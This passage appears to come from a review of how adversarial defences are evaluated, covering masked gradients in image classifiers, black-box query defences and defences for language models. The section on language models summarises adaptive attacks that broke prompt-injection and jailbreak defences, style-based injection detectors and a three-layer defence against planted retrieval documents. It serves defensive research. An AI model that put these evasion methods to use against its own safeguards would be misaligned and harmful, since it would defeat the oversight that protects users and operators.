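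For the certified MNIST network, a proof guarantees that at least 93.32 per cent of the test images are safe. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between 93.32 and 93.96 per cent, so no attack can lower the figure by more than 0.64 points. The other rows have no proven lower limit.

### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

After these warnings, the share of defence papers that included an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to estimates by Tramèr and colleagues. They re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already undergone such an attack, and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so their results do not show how often defences fail in general, but they do show that including an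 adaptive attack in a paper is weak evidence that the defence works. A common mistake was to reuse, unchanged, an attack that had broken an earlier defence.

At least three of the failures involved masking. One was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer in order to make gradients useless. As the input changes, the loss stays almost constant and then jumps. Its designers claimed 13.1 per cent accuracy under attack for an ordinary network and 50.0 per cent for an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image to recover the slope across many jumps. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0 and 0.16 per cent respectively.

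A defence that replaces the cross-entropy loss in training failed for a similar reason. A third defence, which uses error-correcting codes, unintentionally computed $\log(e^y)$. This should return $y$, but $e^y$ can overflow or round to zero, which makes the gradient unstable. Removing the redundant step allowed attacks to break the defence.

*The Odds are Odd*, a method for detecting adversarial examples, failed although its gradients were usable. It adds random noise $\eta$ to the input and measures how far the margin $m$ of the predicted class falls:

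$$m(x) - \mathbb{E}_\eta[m(x+\eta)].$$

The detector rejects an input if adding noise causes an unusually large drop in the margin for the predicted class. PGD produces images with an abnormally high margin for the wrong class, and noise reduces that margin sharply. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops just beyond the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label. The detector can therefore recognise both kinds of image, and its designers claimed a detection rate of 71.4 per cent at a budget of 8/255. They had also tried averaging over the noise, with little success.

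Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for adversarial examples whose logits resembled those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught 17 per cent of these. When they averaged this objective over the noise, the detector caught none, and the classifier was wrong every time. The earlier attacks had followed their gradients successfully, but those gradients led to images that the detector was built to catch.

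Tramèr and colleagues call a loss *inconsistent* if reaching its best value does not guarantee a successful attack. Avoiding such losses is among the lessons they draw from five of the thirteen defences. Better gradients cannot fix the problem, because even a perfect optimiser could end at an input that does not fool the model.

One defence was a *generative classifier* that combined three networks, four loss terms and a detector. Its designers' attacks did not reduce accuracy on MNIST to zero even at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image uniformly grey, so those attacks were too weak. Tramèr and colleagues then tried thousands of random perturbations per image, and accuracy fell below 50 per cent. But the classifier's scores were so noisy that it also mislabelled unaltered images in 5 to 10 per cent of runs. At 5 per cent, an attacker who submits the same image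 14 times has about an even chance of seeing an error. The drop in accuracy was therefore evidence that the classifier was unstable, but it did not establish how well the defence resisted adversarial perturbations.

### Fixed suites, automated search and AI agents

AutoAttack would not have replaced this work. It searches for inputs that a classifier mislabels and has no objective for getting past a separate detector. It also uses whatever gradients the software returns, even if a component makes them useless. Square offers some protection against that but is a weaker search. On k-winners-take-all, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 18.50 per cent, while the adaptive attack reduced it to 0.16 per cent. The two tests probably used different networks, since the claimed accuracies differ slightly, but the gap is still large enough to matter.

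Designers can also keep adjusting a defence until it passes any fixed test they can run themselves, and may end up with one that resists only those particular attacks. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, the public leaderboard, lists the best known accuracy for each defence next to its AutoAttack result. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard covered more than 120 models by then.

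Later work suggests that a program can do some of the adapting, although Tramèr and colleagues conclude that none can because each defence needs its own analysis. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) breaks published adaptive attacks into reusable parts and searches for a combination that suits a given defence. On ten of 24 defended models, it found between 3.0 and 50.8 per cent more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and it did about as well or better on the others. Because the search can only recombine known parts, it would probably have missed the weakness in *The Odds are Odd* unless someone had already supplied a suitable objective.

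AI agents that read a paper and write code could in principle work out such an objective themselves. Talluri summarises AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and co-authors that tested how well language models can break published defences without human help. The best agent broke 75 per cent of defences rewritten as tidy exercises but only 13 per cent of those in their original research code. A stronger language model broke 54 and 21 per cent respectively. Talluri attributes the gap to the complexity of real code, with its many libraries and software versions.

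These figures are for models from 2025, and newer agents may do better. An adversarial example found by an agent is as valid as one found by a person, but the evaluator learns little from an agent's failure without knowing how often it breaks defences that are known to be weak. On the original research code in this benchmark, even the stronger model failed to break about four in five defences.

### Defences for language models

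Gradient attacks are harder to carry out on language models because text consists of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but cannot alter a token slightly. They can use the gradient to predict which replacement token might raise the loss, but the prediction is often wrong because the replacement is a large change. A gradient attack may therefore fail even if the defence does nothing to the gradients, so its failure is weaker evidence of robustness.

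Other kinds of search work well on text. Talluri cites a gradient-free method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites prompts for another. It succeeded 60 to 80 per cent of the time with about 20 queries. The choice of objective matters as much as it does for images. In another study Talluri cites, a new objective raised the success rate against a defended model from 2 to 50 per cent.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) summarises two studies from 2025 that systematically tested published defences. Zhan and co-authors ran adaptive attacks on eight defences against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI assistant will read. The attacks broke all eight defences, with success rates above 50 per cent. Nasr and co-authors extended the work to defences against jailbreaks, attempts to make a model produce forbidden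 content, and reported success rates above 90 per cent against twelve defences. These results repeat the pattern from image classifiers, but they are not evidence of gradient masking, because a defence can fail for other reasons. For instance, a filter that looks for certain phrases fails when the attacker uses different ones.

Munirathinam also attacked two new detectors of prompt injection. One compares the input with known attacks, using a method biologists use to align genetic sequences. It caught 19 of 20 attacks before the attacker adapted to it and none afterwards. The other looks for sudden changes in writing style, and its detection rate fell from 100 per cent to zero. A combination of several detectors still caught all 20 of the attacks designed to evade the style detector. Munirathinam takes this as partial support for combining defences, but the attacker had adapted only to the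 style detector, so this was mostly a non-adaptive test of the combination.

*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests a three-layer defence against an attacker who adapts to it. The defence protects a language model that looks up documents before it answers. The first layer screens new documents, the second ranks retrieved ones by how trustworthy they seem, and the third compares the answers of three language models. Against planted documents from an earlier study, the layers cut the attacker's success rate from 79 to 1 per cent. Mohanty and colleagues then changed how the planted documents were presented, and all 500 they tested got past the first layer. The attack now succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the same attack on an undefended system.

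The remaining layers failed together because they relied on the same retrieved documents. When nearly all of those documents were false, the three models agreed on the false answer. Their agreement reached 0.96 out of 1, and the attack succeeded almost every time.

The defence still had some effect, at least against the attacks that Mohanty and colleagues tried. Documents reworked to get past the first layer were less persuasive than the originals, with a success rate of 56 per cent instead of 79 on an undefended system.

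### Defences against weaker attackers

Some designers aim only to make attacks harder for people without access to the model's internals. This is a reasonable goal, since companies often let customers query a model without releasing its weights. Athalye and colleagues left one such defence, ensemble adversarial training, out of their 2018 study because it claimed only black-box robustness. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) considers whether a defence that fails against a white-box attacker may still be useful against a weaker one, and compares how nine defences perform against black-box attackers of different strengths.

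Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, deliberately mislead such attackers. Their defence leaves the classifier unchanged but alters the probabilities it returns. Let $f$ be the gap between the two highest true probabilities and $\tilde{f}$ the same gap in the returned ones. For each query, the defence approximately solves

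$$\min_{\tilde{y}}\; \nabla_x f(x) \cdot \nabla_x \tilde{f}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat{y} - \tilde{y}\|_1 \le \xi,$$

where $\hat{y}$ and $\tilde{y}$ are the true and returned probabilities and $\xi$ limits the distortion. A negative product means that a small step along the gradient the attacker sees would widen the true gap instead of closing it. The defence also keeps the predicted label the same, so accuracy on clean images does not fall.

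Each attack could make up to 1,000 queries per image. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the defence reduced the Square attack's success rate from 87.76 to 4.15 per cent in the $\ell_2$ norm and from 99.38 to 30.71 per cent in $\ell_\infty$. These are large reductions for a defence that needs no retraining and adds about 15 per cent to the running time.

The defence never changes a label, so the minimum distortion of every image stays the same. A white-box attacker can ignore the altered probabilities and attack the classifier underneath. An attacker who uses only labels would be unaffected. Papernot and colleagues' substitute method is such an attack, and it needed 800 labels to attack the digit classifiers described earlier, fewer than the 1,000 queries allowed here. Attacking larger images would probably require more labels.

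The theory behind the defence also suggests that it slows attacks rather than preventing them. An attacker might try a small random step and keep it if the returned gap shrinks. If the true and returned gradients differ by an angle $\theta$, the attacker makes the wrong decision with probability $\theta/\pi$. In tests on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle was about 25 to 28 degrees, which gives an error rate of roughly 15 per cent. An attacker who is right 85 per cent of the time can still make progress with enough queries. This calculation does not strictly apply to the Square attack, which takes large steps, and the measured effect on that attack was much bigger.

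Javeri and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on an ImageNet classifier, which succeeded on 24.04 and 30.12 per cent of images. They report the higher figure as the worst case, but an attacker who tried both could succeed on as many as 54 per cent if the attacks worked on different images. One of the attacks repeats each query and averages the answers, which cannot help against a defence that always gives the same answer. The plain Square attack had already succeeded on 33.83 per cent of images in $\ell_\infty$ and 12.38 per cent in $\ell_2$. If the adaptive tests used $\ell_\infty$, both adaptive attacks did worse than plain Square and were too weak to support the claimed robustness.

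The defence distorts the probabilities that customers receive. On ImageNet, the returned probabilities differed from the true ones by an average of 0.58 in the $\ell_1$ norm, so the defence moved about 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others. This matters to anyone who uses the probabilities to decide when to trust the model.

Whether making an attack need more resources counts as security depends on who controls those resources. Athalye and colleagues' objection to counting an attack's slowness as security is convincing when the attacker has the model and can run a computer for longer. A company that offers a model online can charge for queries, limit their number and close suspicious accounts, so a tenfold increase in the queries required may stop some attackers. Others may spread their queries over many accounts. The effort of devising an adaptive attack gives limited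 protection, because others can reuse a published method.

If a defence relies on making attacks take more effort, its designer should include that effort in the claim, for instance as the share of images that an attacker can fool with 1,000 queries, and should show how that share grows with 10,000 or 100,000. For gradient confusion, the most informative further tests would be a label-only attack and a substitute model trained on labels, because neither uses the probabilities that the defence alters.
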